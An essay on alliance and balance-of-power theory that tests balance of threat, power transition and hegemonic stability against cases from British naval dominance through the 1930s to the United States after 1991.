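Total strength, distance and the kind of forces a state has can all be measured before other states react. It is harder to judge apparent intentions and to decide how much each factor matters. For Britain in 1904, Russia had the largest army and was closest to India, France had the largest rival fleet, and Germany was the nearest power with a new and openly announced battleship programme. Walt gives no formula for combining these factors, so a scholar who knows that Britain eventually fought Germany can easily decide that the battleships mattered most.

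In his 1991 review essay *Alliances, balance, and stability*, Glenn Snyder found the same vagueness in Walt's definition of a balance of threat. Walt writes as if two sides are balanced when they are equally dangerous. Snyder thought it odd to call a defender dangerous, and complained that the word confuses a state's strength with its determination. Walt later allowed that a state can balance against another while staying on good terms with it. This is realistic, but it leaves even fewer kinds of behaviour that would contradict his theory.

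A fairer test uses evidence from before each decision, such as public demands, naval laws and what ministers wrote to one another. The threat account fits that evidence well for 1875 and 1905. It fits only moderately well for the Franco-Russian alliance, because Russia was reacting to Germany ending their friendship rather than to any new demand. Contemporaries disagreed about German intentions, and the British official Eyre Crowe argued in a 1907 memorandum that Britain did not need to know them to resist Germany.

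### Overtaking as a cause of war

In *The War Ledger*, Organski and Kugler (1980) tested power transition theory on the years from 1860 to 1975. For pairs of states contending for the leading position, they checked whether one had overtaken the other in national output during each period of roughly twenty years. Ten of their twenty cases involved an overtaking, and five of those ended in war. None of the ten cases without an overtaking did.

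If five wars had been scattered at random over the twenty cases, the chance that all five would fall on the ten overtakings is about 1.6 per cent (252 in 15,504). But the five were not independent, because a world war counts once for each pair of contenders that fought in it. The chance is about 11 per cent if the evidence amounts to three separate wars, and 24 per cent if it amounts to two. Half of the overtakings passed without war, so an overtaking was at most a necessary condition for these wars.

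Houweling and Siccama later found that overtaking predicted war among all the major powers, not just the contenders. De Soysa, Oneal and Park (1997) repeated their analysis in *Testing Power-Transition Theory Using Alternative Measures of National Capabilities* and also found substantial support, but how much depended on the measure of power and on which states they counted. The German case shows why the measure matters. Germany passed Britain in steel production before 1900 and in total output around 1910, but its navy was still less than half the size of Britain's in 1914.

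Organski had limited his theory to the industrial age, when states could grow quickly without conquest. Kim (1992), in *Power Transitions and Great Power War from Westphalia to Waterloo*, dropped this limit by also counting the strength states gained from their allies, and found that near-equality between rival sides made war more likely in 1648–1815 as well. His estimated probability of war rises from 0.62 for the most unequal pair in his data, where one side had 15 per cent of the other's strength, to 0.96 for a perfectly equal pair.

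Kim measured power by army size, population and sea power, and left out Austria and Prussia because he lacked naval figures for them. Both fought in most of the wars against Louis XIV or Napoleon. He also warned that some of his cases were not independent. Counting allies adds another problem, because the Grand Alliance of 1701 and the coalition of 1813 gathered members until they were strong enough to fight. Equality between the two sides may therefore sometimes be a result of an approaching war and not its cause.

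### The United States overtakes Britain

The American economy passed Britain's in the 1870s and was more than twice its size by 1913, but the two countries did not fight. This is the standard example of a peaceful transition.

Britain and the United States did quarrel. In 1895 President Grover Cleveland threatened to impose a settlement of the border between Venezuela and British Guiana, and Britain accepted the arbitration it had earlier refused. In 1901 it gave up its treaty right to a share in any canal across Central America. Two years later the British member of a joint tribunal sided with the Americans over the Alaskan border. In 1922 Britain agreed by treaty to equality in battleships with the United States, which it had never been willing to grant Germany.

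Power transition writers explain this by saying that the United States was satisfied with the existing order. Americans traded heavily with Britain and shared its language and many of its political ideas. But the United States also had high tariffs, seized most of Spain's remaining colonies in 1898, and wanted Britain out of its way in the Caribbean. Calling it satisfied because it didn't fight would be circular, which is the same mistake Walt's critics accuse him of.

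Walt's factors explain why the United States overtook Britain peacefully at least as well. The United States was 3,000 miles away and had a small army, although it could have invaded Canada. Britain also had a reason to conciliate it, since Britain faced rivals closer to home and could not risk another enemy. The American case is the best evidence for peaceful overtaking, but the peace may have depended partly on Germany's rise, which ended in war.

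### Why a leader might be welcome

Some economists and political scientists think other states can gain so much from a leader that they prefer to keep it. Charles Kindleberger, an American economic historian, first made this argument in *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973). He argued that the Depression was so long and deep because no country was keeping the world economy going. In a crisis, some country has to buy goods that others cannot sell elsewhere, keep lending abroad and supply cash to failing banks. Britain had done much of this before 1914 but could no longer afford to. The United States could afford it but was unwilling, and in 1930 it raised its tariffs instead.

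Gilpin extended the idea to security and to the rules of trade, and it became known as hegemonic stability theory. In this theory, "hegemon" is used more loosely to mean a leader that others mostly accept.

Suppose that patrolling the sea lanes costs 40 a year, and that safe trade is worth 60 to the leading state and 15 to each of four others. None of the four would pay for the patrols alone, but the leader gains 20 by paying for all of them, and the others benefit for free. Now suppose a coalition weakens the leader until all five trade equally, and safe trade is worth 24 to each. No state will pay 40 to gain 24. If the five shared the cost at 8 each, each would gain 16, slightly more than the 15 each of the four gained before, but they will do this only if they trust each other to pay.

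Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that states can often reach such agreements, particularly if the leader has already set up institutions that let them check on one another. A leader can also charge the others for its services, or deny those services to states it dislikes. The others then have less reason to be grateful and more reason to worry.

Germany before 1914 had both reactions. It gained a great deal from the British order, since Britain was its largest export market and let German goods in almost duty-free, though Germany had put up its own tariffs in 1879. Tirpitz and his supporters focused on Britain's control of the seas this trade crossed, and argued that only a strong fleet would make it safe. A British campaign for imperial tariffs, which began in 1903, made them more suspicious, although voters rejected it in 1906. Within weeks of war breaking out in August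 1914, the Royal Navy had cut Germany off from most of its overseas trade.

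## Arming alone or allying, tested on the 1930s

When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the Treaty of Versailles still limited Germany's army to 100,000 soldiers and banned Germany from having an air force. Britain, France and the Soviet Union were much better armed. Over the next six years all three rearmed and negotiated with possible allies, but in September 1939 the Soviet Union joined Germany in invading Poland. Britain and the Soviet Union did not fight Germany on the same side until June 1941, a year after France had surrendered.

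### Comparing the two kinds of balancing

Allying is usually faster than arming. A treaty can add an existing army to a state's side within weeks, while developing new weapons takes years. Britain's Spitfire fighter first flew in March 1936 and reached its first squadron in August 1938. But an ally's army may be in the wrong place, and governments can negotiate for months and still fail to agree.

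Arming costs more money than allying. In the 1930s, the British Treasury worried that rearming too fast would use up the gold and foreign currency the country would need in a long war. But a government that promises to defend another state gives up some control over when it goes to war.

A state can rely on its own army more than on an ally, which might make a separate peace. Suppose a government needs 20 more divisions. It can raise them itself in three years, or ally now with a state that has 30 divisions and a 60 per cent chance of keeping its word. The alliance adds 18 divisions on average, but the government will actually get either 30 or none, and may not know which until the war starts.

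Arming and allying can both alarm a rival. With arming, the alarm depends on the weapons, and Britain's short-range fighters posed no threat to Germany. An alliance between states on opposite sides of a rival is more alarming, because it suggests a war on two fronts. Hitler used France's pact with the Soviet Union as an excuse to remilitarize the Rhineland in 1936, which he probably wanted to do anyway.

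If arms and allies are two ways of getting the same security, states with more allies should spend less on arms. Statistical support for this is weak. In 1987, Benjamin Most and Randolph Siverson found little sign of it among European states between 1870 and 1914, and DiGiuseppe and Shea still describe the findings as mixed in *Alliances, signals of support, and military effort* (2021). One likely reason is that a frightened government does both at once, as Britain did in 1939, so spending and alliances rise together even if each could partly replace the other.

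DiGiuseppe and Poast (2016), in *Arms versus Democratic Allies*, argue that a state allied with a democracy can safely spend less on its own forces because democracies keep their promises more reliably. Czechoslovakia allied with democratic France in 1924 but still built strong frontier fortifications, and it had 34 divisions by 1938, when France abandoned it.

### Who spent what

In the table, the American historian Berenice Carroll estimated the shares of output, the dollar figures come from the Correlates of War project, and the Soviet figures are official shares of the state budget.

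| | 1933 | 1934 | 1935 | 1936 | 1937 | 1938 | 1939 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, share of output | 3% | 6% | 8% | 13% | 13% | 17% | 23% |
| Britain, share of output | 3% | 3% | 2% | 5% | 7% | 8% | 22% |
| Soviet Union, share of state budget | 3% | 9% | 11% | 16% | 17% | 19% | 26% |
| Germany, millions of dollars | 452 | 709 | 1,607 | 2,332 | 3,298 | 7,415 | 12,000 |
| Britain, millions of dollars | 333 | 540 | 646 | 892 | 1,245 | 1,863 | 7,896 |
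| France, millions of dollars | 524 | 707 | 867 | 995 | 890 | 919 | 1,024 |

In 1933 Britain and France together spent nearly twice as much on defence as Germany. By 1935 Germany was spending slightly more than both combined, and by 1938 more than two and a half times as much. These dollar figures exaggerate Germany's lead, because Germany kept its official exchange rate artificially high and the French franc lost more than half its value between 1936 and 1938. In francs, French spending rose a good deal. Soviet budget shares are also hard to compare with the others, but Western estimates put Soviet defence spending at roughly 8 per cent of output in 1937 and 17 per cent in 1940.

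All of Germany's main opponents were arming well before the war. Germany had started from a much lower level, but it had started sooner and devoted more of its economy to arms.

### From Stresa to Munich, 1935–1938

In March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany had an air force and would bring back conscription. The following month Britain, France and Italy met at Stresa, Italy, and promised to oppose treaty breaches that endangered peace. Italy was a useful partner because Mussolini had sent troops to the Austrian border in 1934 after Nazis murdered Austria's chancellor. But the three governments agreed on no joint forces or plan. In June, without consulting the other two, Britain accepted a German surface fleet up to 35 per cent the size of its own. In October Italy invaded Ethiopia. Britain and France supported economic sanctions that left out oil, and these angered Mussolini but did not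 stop him.

France signed a pact with the Soviet Union in May 1935. Each promised to help the other against an unprovoked attack, but French generals avoided detailed military talks, and the Soviet Union had no border with Germany. The Soviet Union also promised to help Czechoslovakia, but only if France did so first.

On 7 March 1936, while the French parliament was still approving the Franco-Soviet pact, Hitler said it broke earlier agreements and sent about 20,000 soldiers into the demilitarised Rhineland. Christensen and Snyder, repeating an example from Waltz, write that the French foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, told the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, that this was Britain's chance to lead the opposition to Germany. Neither country acted. That autumn Belgium gave up its military agreement with France and returned to neutrality, which made it much harder to plan a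 common defence.

Italy moved to Germany's side. In 1936 Hitler told the Italian foreign minister, Galeazzo Ciano, that any change in the Mediterranean balance must favour Italy. Britain and France could not offer that, since Italy's gains would have come at their expense. When Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, Mussolini let it happen.

Hitler then demanded the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia, where most Czechoslovak fortifications stood. According to Christensen and Snyder, a German attack on Czechoslovakia would have required most of Hitler's army and air force, leaving eight divisions in the west, where France would have had a seven-to-one advantage. The fortified line on Germany's western border was only 5 per cent complete, and some of its concrete had not yet set.

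In September 1938 the French commander, Maurice Gamelin, told French politicians that attacking Germany's western fortifications would be a "modernized Somme", but he assured the British that a joint offensive would certainly succeed. Alexander Cadogan, a senior British diplomat, suspected that the French wanted to make a token attack to draw Britain in, then sit behind their own fortifications for six months and wait for a large British army. On 30 September at Munich, Britain, France, Germany and Italy agreed to give Hitler the Sudetenland, without inviting the Czechoslovak or Soviet governments to the talks.

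### The guarantee to Poland

German troops occupied Prague on 15 March 1939. On 31 March the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, promised to support Poland if its independence was threatened, and France joined in the promise. France had refused to fight in 1938 under very good conditions, but now agreed to fight under bad ones. Germany's western line had grown from 517 bunkers to 11,283 by September, and the 35 German divisions in the west that month included seven of the best.

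Neither ally thought it could save Poland. Gamelin expected the Poles to lose but thought their resistance would give France about six months, during which British troops would start to arrive. Britain's leaders feared that Poland was about to make its own deal with Germany, and that France might give up without a firmer British commitment. Christensen and Snyder think the main change for France was Britain's attitude. In 1938 Britain had offered no help in a war over Czechoslovakia, but by the spring of 1939 it was expanding its army.

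The guarantee made things easier for Stalin, because a German attack on Poland would now mean war with Britain and France whatever the Soviet Union did. In a speech on 10 March, before the guarantee, he had said that the democracies were stronger than Germany and that he would not pull their chestnuts out of the fire.

### The Moscow talks and the German-Soviet pact

In April 1939 the Soviet foreign minister, Maxim Litvinov, proposed a full alliance with Britain and France. The British took three weeks to reply and wanted something looser. In May Stalin replaced Litvinov, who was Jewish and closely identified with an anti-German policy, with Vyacheslav Molotov. By late July the three governments had agreed on most of a treaty, but Molotov insisted on a military agreement as well.

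The British and French officers travelled by slow passenger ship and began talks in Moscow on 12 August. The British admiral, Reginald Drax, had brought no written authority to sign anything. The Soviet defence minister, Kliment Voroshilov, asked whether Soviet troops could cross Poland and Romania to reach the Germans. The Polish government refused because it doubted that the troops would ever leave. The Soviet Union therefore could not fight Germany early in the war, so it had no obvious reason to join an alliance that would bring it into the war at once.

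Germany could offer Stalin more. On 20 August Hitler asked him to receive the German foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who reached Moscow on 23 August. That night the two countries signed a non-aggression pact, each promising for ten years not to attack the other or help anyone who did. A secret protocol divided eastern Europe between them. Germany would have western Poland and Lithuania, and the Soviet Union would have eastern Poland, Latvia, Estonia and Finland. Germany also disclaimed any interest in Bessarabia, which Romania had taken from Russia in 1918. A month later Germany gave up most of Lithuania in exchange for more of central Poland. The Soviet government denied until 1989 that the protocol existed.

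The Nazi-Soviet pact was a more effective wedge strategy than any of Bismarck's, because it gave Stalin land that Britain and France could not decently promise and required only neutrality in return. It also temporarily separated Germany from Japan, whose army was losing a battle against Soviet forces in Mongolia that week. Japan's government resigned within days.

Germany invaded Poland on 1 September 1939. Britain and France declared war two days later but did very little, and the Soviet Union invaded from the east on 17 September. Over the next two years, by Johnson's count in *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration*, Germany and the Soviet Union conquered thirteen other sovereign states between them. Before June 1941 the Soviet Union also sold Germany roughly 1.5 million tonnes of grain and 900,000 tonnes of oil, which made the British blockade much less effective.

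### The coalition of 1941, and the cost of waiting

Germany attacked France and the Low Countries on 10 May 1940, and France signed an armistice on 22 June. Stalin had expected a long war in the west. Nikita Khrushchev, who later led the Soviet Union, remembered him asking his colleagues, "Couldn't they put up any resistance at all?"

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, and in July the British and Soviet governments agreed not to make a separate peace. By then the United States was sending Britain weapons on credit but was not at war. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, and Hitler declared war on the United States four days later. Schweller points out that Hitler created this coalition himself, by attacking two powers that did not want to fight him.

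By then German troops held most of the continent and had almost reached Moscow. They had captured more than three million Soviet soldiers, most of whom died in captivity. Fighting in Europe lasted another three and a half years. About 27 million Soviet citizens died in the war, and Germany murdered nearly six million Jews, most of whom lived in places it conquered after August 1939.

We can't know how many of these people an earlier coalition would have saved, but some of the military effects of the delay are easier to trace. By taking Czechoslovakia, Germany removed 34 divisions from the opposing side and gained the Škoda arms works. It later used Czech tanks in the invasion of France. Christensen and Snyder argue that by 1941 Hitler's successive conquests had given him enough industry and raw materials to fight a long war against the Soviet Union despite the blockade.

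### Buck-passing and trust in defence

Christensen and Snyder attribute the delay to governments' beliefs about warfare. If attackers seem likely to win quickly, a state cannot risk letting its ally fall, so it joins the war at once, as Russia did in 1914. If defenders seem to have the advantage, a state can let others do the early fighting. In the 1930s most governments expected another slow war like that of 1914–18. Britain therefore planned to send only a small army to France, France counted on British help, and Stalin counted on both countries.

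Stalin's view of tank warfare is the best evidence for this. General Dmitry Pavlov, back from the civil war in Spain, had convinced him that massed tanks could not break through, and Stalin was shocked when they did. The theory also explains why Russia responded so differently to similar situations in 1914 and 1939.

Christensen and Snyder's explanation, that faith in defence led states to pass the buck, works less well for France. They admit that Gamelin's contradictory estimates suggest the wish to pass the buck often shaped views about defence, rather than the reverse. French policy also changed between September 1938 and March 1939, although nobody had learned anything new about tanks in that time. Christensen and Snyder also say that only four British divisions had reached France by May 1940, but that was the figure for October 1939. By May there were ten, plus three that were only partly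 trained, which was still far fewer than the French had.

Stalin's conduct after June 1940 is a further problem for the theory. He now knew that Germany could win quickly, yet he did not turn to Britain. When the British ambassador, Stafford Cripps, urged him to help restore the European balance of power, Stalin replied that the old balance had oppressed the Soviet Union as well as Germany. But with France out of the war, joining Britain would have brought the whole German army against him, so his caution is also consistent with the theory.

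### Gain and domestic division

Schweller objects that Christensen and Snyder leave out the states that wanted to change the existing order. He compares how much a state would sacrifice to gain something new with how much it would sacrifice to keep what it has. States that care more about gains may become "jackals", which follow a stronger aggressor for a share of the spoils. "Lambs" will sacrifice little for either, often because they are weak or divided at home.

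The dates fit well with the view that these states were jackals, joining the stronger side for a share of the gains. Hungary received Czechoslovak land after Munich, joined Germany's pact against international communism in February 1939, received more land in March and left the League of Nations in April. Italy declared war on France on 10 June 1940, when the French were already beaten. Japan, where a slogan at the time was "Don't miss the bus," allied with Germany that September, after German victories had left French and Dutch colonies in Asia almost undefended.

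The Soviet Union is harder to classify. It gained a lot of territory, and in November 1940 Stalin offered to join Germany, Italy and Japan in return for more. But he had also negotiated with Britain and France until August 1939. Schweller himself says the German-Soviet pact could be either bandwagoning or buck-passing.

He counts France among the lambs, along with Austria, Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia. France was divided in the 1930s, and some on the right feared its socialist-led government of 1936 more than they feared Hitler. But France rearmed, declared war in 1939, and cooperated with Germany only after it had lost.

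Schweller also reports a dispute about whether democracies are slow to balance. Robert Kaufman thought voters and parliaments had delayed Britain and France, although Hitler had given ample warning. Walt replied that Hitler's aims were unclear before Munich and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939. The dates support Walt on the last point, since Britain guaranteed Poland sixteen days after Hitler occupied Prague, his first conquest of a mainly non-German people. Walt's case is weaker for the earlier years, because Germany was already spending 13 per cent of its output on arms in 1936 and, as Evans notes in *Chamberlain and Appeasement*, many British Conservatives sympathised with Hitler's anti-communism.

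### Buying time

Ripsman and Levy (2008) argue in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* that Britain knew a war was probably coming and made concessions to delay it. In their account, British leaders thought the military balance had shifted to Germany by 1936 and expected rearmament to reverse this by the end of the decade. The chiefs of staff had insisted that Britain could not fight Germany, Italy and Japan at once, and according to HistoryNet they wanted Britain to have more weapons and fewer enemies.

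British spending fits this from 1936, when it began to rise quickly. The year gained at Munich also let the Royal Air Force grow from about half a dozen squadrons of modern fighters in September 1938 to around 25 a year later. Chamberlain had shifted money from bombers to fighters after Munich, and by mid-1939 he thought a German air attack would probably fail, which made guaranteeing Poland less frightening.

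The balance on land shifted against Britain and France during the same year. Germany finished much of its western line, gained the Czech weapons and no longer faced the Czech army. The International Churchill Society criticises defenders of Munich for assuming that a war in 1938 would have gone as it did in 1939 and 1940. Germany's army was far weaker in 1938, and the Luftwaffe had no French or Belgian airfields from which to attack Britain.

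It is also doubtful that Chamberlain was mainly buying time. The writer Tim Bouverie told History Hit that after Munich, Chamberlain refused his ministers' requests to speed up rearmament, on the grounds that he had brought back peace. *When states appease* suggests he was trying to reduce the danger from Germany without giving up domestic spending that his party and its voters wanted. Chamberlain probably hoped his concessions would bring peace, while his military advisers hoped they would buy time. Britain doubled its part-time army on paper at the end of March 1939 and introduced conscription in April, about six months after Munich.

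## Why leading sea powers were seldom opposed, and Britain's part in other coalitions

Britain introduced peacetime conscription for the first time in April 1939. It had long relied on its navy for its own safety, and partly on other countries' armies to keep any one state from dominating the continent. Political scientists call such a state an offshore balancer, meaning a power protected by sea that joins continental wars only when one state threatens to dominate.

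Britain helped stop Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. It was also the world's strongest naval power for about two centuries, and other states combined against it far less often than against the states with the strongest armies. If great powers opposed whichever state was strongest in any respect, Britain should have been one of their main targets.

### What Britain did on the continent

The American political scientist Christopher Layne introduced the term "offshore balancing" in a 1997 article about American strategy. Mearsheimer and Walt have since urged the United States to adopt the policy. The United States would leave regional powers to contain a rising neighbour and step in only if they could not. This is buck-passing by a state prepared to fight in the end. The sea makes waiting safer, because an army that has beaten its neighbours on land still has to cross it.

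Britain often began its part in a coalition by paying another state to fight. In 1758 it promised £670,000 a year to Frederick II of Prussia, who was fighting France, Austria and Russia at once. His war occupied French troops in Germany while British expeditions captured Quebec and Montreal. By 1762 Britain had most of what it wanted, and a new government let the subsidy lapse while Prussia was still at war.

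When Britain sent its own soldiers, it usually sent few at first. About 100,000 went to France in August 1914, when the French army mobilised well over two million. Britain was most likely to send troops when the Low Countries were threatened, because a hostile fleet in Dutch or Belgian harbours would be close to the Thames. Elizabeth I sent troops there in 1585, and Britain and France were at war within months of the French occupying Belgium in 1792. In August 1914 a divided British cabinet agreed to fight only after Germany demanded passage through Belgium.

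Joining a coalition late could lead to heavy losses. The military historians Williamson Murray and Peter Mansoor, in an abstract posted by the Rising Powers Initiative, argue that the wars of island powers show how badly their continental allies needed ground troops. Although they want the United States to make firm commitments to allies in Europe and Asia, the First World War supports their historical claim. Britain eventually had close to two million soldiers in France, and more than 700,000 British servicemen died in the war. German planners in 1914 knew how small the first British force would be and expected it to matter little, so Britain's wealth and navy did not deter them.

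### Did Britain hold the balance?

Eyre Crowe, the official who urged resistance to Germany in 1907, called it almost a historical truism that England sided against the strongest state. British writers liked to describe their country as holding the balance, as if it stood outside the rivalries of other states and joined whichever side was weaker.

Britain did not always oppose the strongest power in Europe. England joined France against Spain in 1657, when France was about to become the stronger of the two, and in 1672 it helped Louis XIV attack the Dutch. In 1733 France and Spain attacked Austria in a war that began over the Polish throne. Britain had promised two years earlier to defend Austria's lands, but the prime minister, Robert Walpole, stayed out. He told the queen that 50,000 men had died in Europe that year and not one of them was English. France had also agreed with the Dutch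 to leave the Austrian Netherlands alone, which removed Britain's usual reason to fight. Austria lost Naples and Sicily, and France secured the right to inherit Lorraine.

Walpole could have replied that France was nowhere near dominating Europe, and that an offshore balancer does not have to join every war. That defence works less well for 1864–71, when Britain stood by while Prussia became the strongest land power on the continent, and it fails for 1936. Danger to the Low Countries explains Britain's decisions somewhat better than the strength of the leading state does, but even it does not explain 1672, when Charles II wanted French money.

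Describing Britain as a neutral balancer is also misleading for the period when it was most active, because it had colonies and trade of its own to win. Britain fought seven wars against France between 1689 and 1815, and in most of them it was the coalition's steadiest member and subsidized its allies.

### Crowe on why others put up with the Royal Navy

Crowe also considered in his memorandum why other states had not united against Britain's own dominance. A state that rules the sea, he wrote, is "the neighbour of every country accessible by sea". He thought such a state would naturally inspire jealousy and fear everywhere, and he did not believe that a small island that imported its food could survive a combination of the whole world. He argued that Britain could prevent one only by keeping its policy in line with the interests of most other nations, which included independence and free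 trade. Britain opposed whoever threatened to conquer them, and he thought they feared a free-trading Britain less than they would fear a protectionist state with the same fleet.

Crowe was writing for the British foreign secretary, and his account was too favourable to Britain. The Royal Navy had bombarded neutral Copenhagen in 1807 to seize the Danish fleet, and in the Opium War of 1839–42 it forced China to open more of its ports. Free trade can't be the whole explanation either, because Britain had the strongest navy for more than a century before it gave up protection in the 1840s.

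His argument is still useful for prediction. He held that naval supremacy naturally alarms other states, and that only considerate policy keeps them from uniting against it. If so, a dominant sea power that began to threaten its friends or obstruct their trade should face a growing coalition.

### Five centuries of alliances

Levy and Thompson reached a different view by comparing coalitions on land and at sea. They measured naval strength using a series, starting in 1494, that Thompson had compiled with the political scientist George Modelski. It counts each leading navy's main warships, and the type counted changes with technology, from sailing warships to battleships and then to aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines. They used the series to see how concentrated naval power was at any time, and compared this with how often great powers allied against the leading sea power, how many of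 them joined, and how often they allied with the leader instead.

If the balancing argument held at sea, coalitions against the leading power should have become more common and larger as its lead grew. Levy and Thompson found that they became less common and smaller. Great powers also allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and in larger numbers. In Europe, according to Levy and Thompson's *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), great powers systematically opposed land powers that were approaching hegemony, but did not systematically oppose the strongest land power when it was still well short of hegemony.

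Their explanation, which American Power's *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010) quotes at length, is that governments most fear large armies, which can cross a frontier, occupy territory, depose the rulers and impose a new political system. Sea powers have smaller armies and less reason to use them against other great powers, because they build navies mainly to protect and expand trade. Other states may resent poor terms of trade or lack of access to distant markets, but they fear invasion much more. The English writer Norman Angell made a similar point in 1915, while the Royal Navy was trying to keep food from reaching Germany. He argued that British sea power, unlike militarism, did not encroach on other peoples' freedom.

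Levy and Thompson add that the leading sea power has usually been the leading economy too, as the Dutch were in the seventeenth century and the British in the eighteenth and nineteenth. Other great powers can therefore gain by siding with it. It may protect them from a land power next door, give them access to its markets, or share the spoils of a war it is likely to win. Some of what it provides also benefits states that contribute nothing, as hegemonic stability theory holds. *Why Offshore Balancing Won't Work*, in The National Interest, goes further and credits a single great naval power with keeping order at sea for about five centuries.

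The explanation covers only the threat to other great powers. Britain conquered much of India and a large part of Africa with armies that arrived by sea, so the description of a trading state with little interest in territory does not fit its conduct there. Levy and Thompson limit their claim about respect for sovereignty to leading powers in the more developed areas.

### Harmless, or too strong to oppose

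The same pattern could also arise because rivals expect to lose. If one state has 60 warships and its three rivals have 20, 15 and 5, it is already a hegemon at sea and would defeat all three combined. As the leader's share rises from 35 per cent to 60, a coalition becomes less likely to win, so governments may stop forming coalitions for that reason alone, however much they dislike the leader.

The economics of navies makes this more likely. *Sea Power*, a Mercatus Center paper, uses a formal model to explain why naval strength is more concentrated than strength on land. Navies have high fixed costs and need a lot of capital. Data on more than two dozen navies from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries support the model.

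High fixed costs put a coalition at a disadvantage because each member has to pay them separately. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state must spend 50 on dockyards, gun foundries and officers before it can have a navy, and that each warship then costs 1. A leader that spends 200 gets 150 ships. Two rivals that spend 100 each get 50 ships apiece, so together they match the leader's spending but have only two-thirds as many ships. If the fixed cost were 10, as it might be for an army, the leader would have 190 units and the rivals 180 between them.

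Levy and Thompson's finding that great powers often allied with the leader doesn't settle the matter, since a weak state may join a strong one out of resignation. The finding may also reflect how leaders emerge. *Following the Leader*, a book about how patterns of alliance spread, describes how one great power comes out of a major war far ahead of the rest and then forms a core alliance with other great powers against the main danger of the new period. Britain in 1815 and the United States after 1945 both led such alliances, each made possible by a war against a land power.

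The two explanations imply different responses when a dominant sea power gets into trouble. Other states should mostly leave it alone if they tolerate it because it does them little harm, but they should use the opportunity to oppose it if they tolerate it because they cannot normally win.

### Blagden's objections

David Blagden, a British scholar of international security, criticised the 2010 article in a 2011 exchange with Levy and Thompson in the journal *International Security*.

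He objected that they had not separated the effect of having a strong navy from that of being an island. Water protects an island's neighbours from it as well as protecting it from them, so other states might fear Britain less simply because it would have trouble landing an army. The Dutch Republic, which was not an island, was the leading sea power when England and France attacked it in 1672. Japan in the 1930s was an island state with one of the three largest navies, and it alarmed other states because it also had a huge army in China. These cases suggest that the size and use of the army matter more than either the navy or being an island, which is close to what Levy and Thompson argue.

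Blagden also pointed out that they had counted alliances but not arming. France had little hope of an ally against Britain in the 1850s, but it built the first ocean-going ironclad warship, *Gloire*, and started an arms race that greatly worried the British government. Tirpitz's battleships were also a form of internal balancing, though they may have had other purposes.

His remaining complaint was about coastal defence. A state that fears a stronger navy can keep it away from its shores without matching it, by using forts, mines, torpedo boats, submarines and, more recently, missiles. A study that counts only the largest warships leaves out most of these defences, so it could miss the most common way of resisting a sea power.

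Levy and Thompson defended their conclusion in the same exchange. They had asked whether states ally against the leading global power, and had already acknowledged in the original article that frightened states may arm as well as ally. This defends their finding about alliances, but not the broader claim that great powers left the leading navy unopposed. Blagden's evidence on arming seems to me a serious objection to that claim.

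### The war of 1778–1783

The clearest coalition against Britain formed when it was in difficulty. Its American colonies had rebelled in 1775, and in October 1777 the rebels captured a British army at Saratoga. France allied with them four months later. Spain joined France in 1779, hoping to recover Gibraltar, Minorca and Florida, and Britain declared war on the Dutch at the end of 1780.

France and Spain together had more large warships than Britain. In the summer of 1779 they sent more than sixty into the Channel to cover an invasion of England, but disease among the crews and disagreements over the plan ended the attempt. In September 1781 a French fleet kept the Royal Navy out of Chesapeake Bay, and the British army trapped at Yorktown surrendered the next month. Under the peace of 1783 Britain recognised American independence and gave up Florida and Minorca to Spain, but kept Gibraltar.

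Britain had fought its earlier wars against France with allies on the continent who kept French troops busy, but this time it had none. The French foreign minister, Vergennes, also refused to be drawn into a war between Austria and Prussia in 1778, so France could spend its money on ships.

The American War of Independence supports the view that states had tolerated British power partly because they could not beat it. France wanted revenge for losing Canada in 1763 and struck as soon as it had a good opportunity. But the coalition's members, France and Spain, were the next two naval and colonial powers, and the land powers Austria, Prussia and Russia did not join. This fits Levy and Thompson's expectation that sea powers threaten one another more than they threaten land powers. The allies took colonies and islands but, apart from a brief plan to invade, did not try to break up Britain itself.

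### The leagues of armed neutrality

Several states that stayed out of that war still combined against Britain over trade. The Royal Navy stopped neutral ships and confiscated French and Spanish goods on board. Early in 1780 Catherine II of Russia declared that neutral ships could trade freely along the coasts of countries at war, that enemy goods on them were safe unless they were weapons or similar supplies, and that a blockade counted only if warships were there to enforce it. Denmark and Sweden joined her that year and agreed to protect their merchant ships with their navies. Prussia, Austria, Portugal and Naples followed by 1783.

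Crowe's theory fits this well. Britain had interfered with other countries' trade, and most of neutral Europe joined in a league to object, but the league had little force behind it. When the Dutch decided to join, Britain went to war with them before they could claim the league's protection, and Catherine did not help them.

Russia, Denmark, Sweden and Prussia formed a second league in December 1800. Prussia occupied Hanover the next spring, and a British fleet under Hyde Parker and Nelson attacked the Danes at Copenhagen in April 1801. By then conspirators had murdered Tsar Paul, the league's main sponsor. His son Alexander reached an agreement with Britain in June.

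Whether these leagues were balancing coalitions depends on the definition. They included great powers, they were aimed at the leading sea power, and the second one led to fighting. But their members wanted Britain to change its rules for searching ships, and they would probably have been content if it had. A coalition against Napoleon could not have settled for a change of that kind. If scholars count the leagues, the difference between land and sea powers becomes smaller, although the leagues were shorter-lived and weaker than most of the coalitions against France.

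### The United States after 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States lost its only equal. In the early 2000s it accounted for roughly two-fifths of the world's military spending and had allies on every inhabited continent. No coalition formed against it, which many scholars thought was a puzzle for balance-of-power theory. Levy and Thompson replied that the theory had never applied to leading sea powers, so the lack of a coalition did not need explaining.

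Brooks and Wohlforth (2008), in *World Out of Balance*, explain the same fact by American strength. In their view a coalition could have checked a state that was merely becoming dominant, but the United States was already too far ahead. Its possible rivals are also one another's neighbours. If China, Russia, Japan or Germany had armed enough to challenge the United States, it would first have frightened the states next door, which could have turned to Washington for help.

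American strategists disagree about how long this can last. Defense Priorities distinguishes primacists, who believe American dominance is stable and the best arrangement available, from restrainers, who expect it to overextend the country and provoke other powers into balancing against it.

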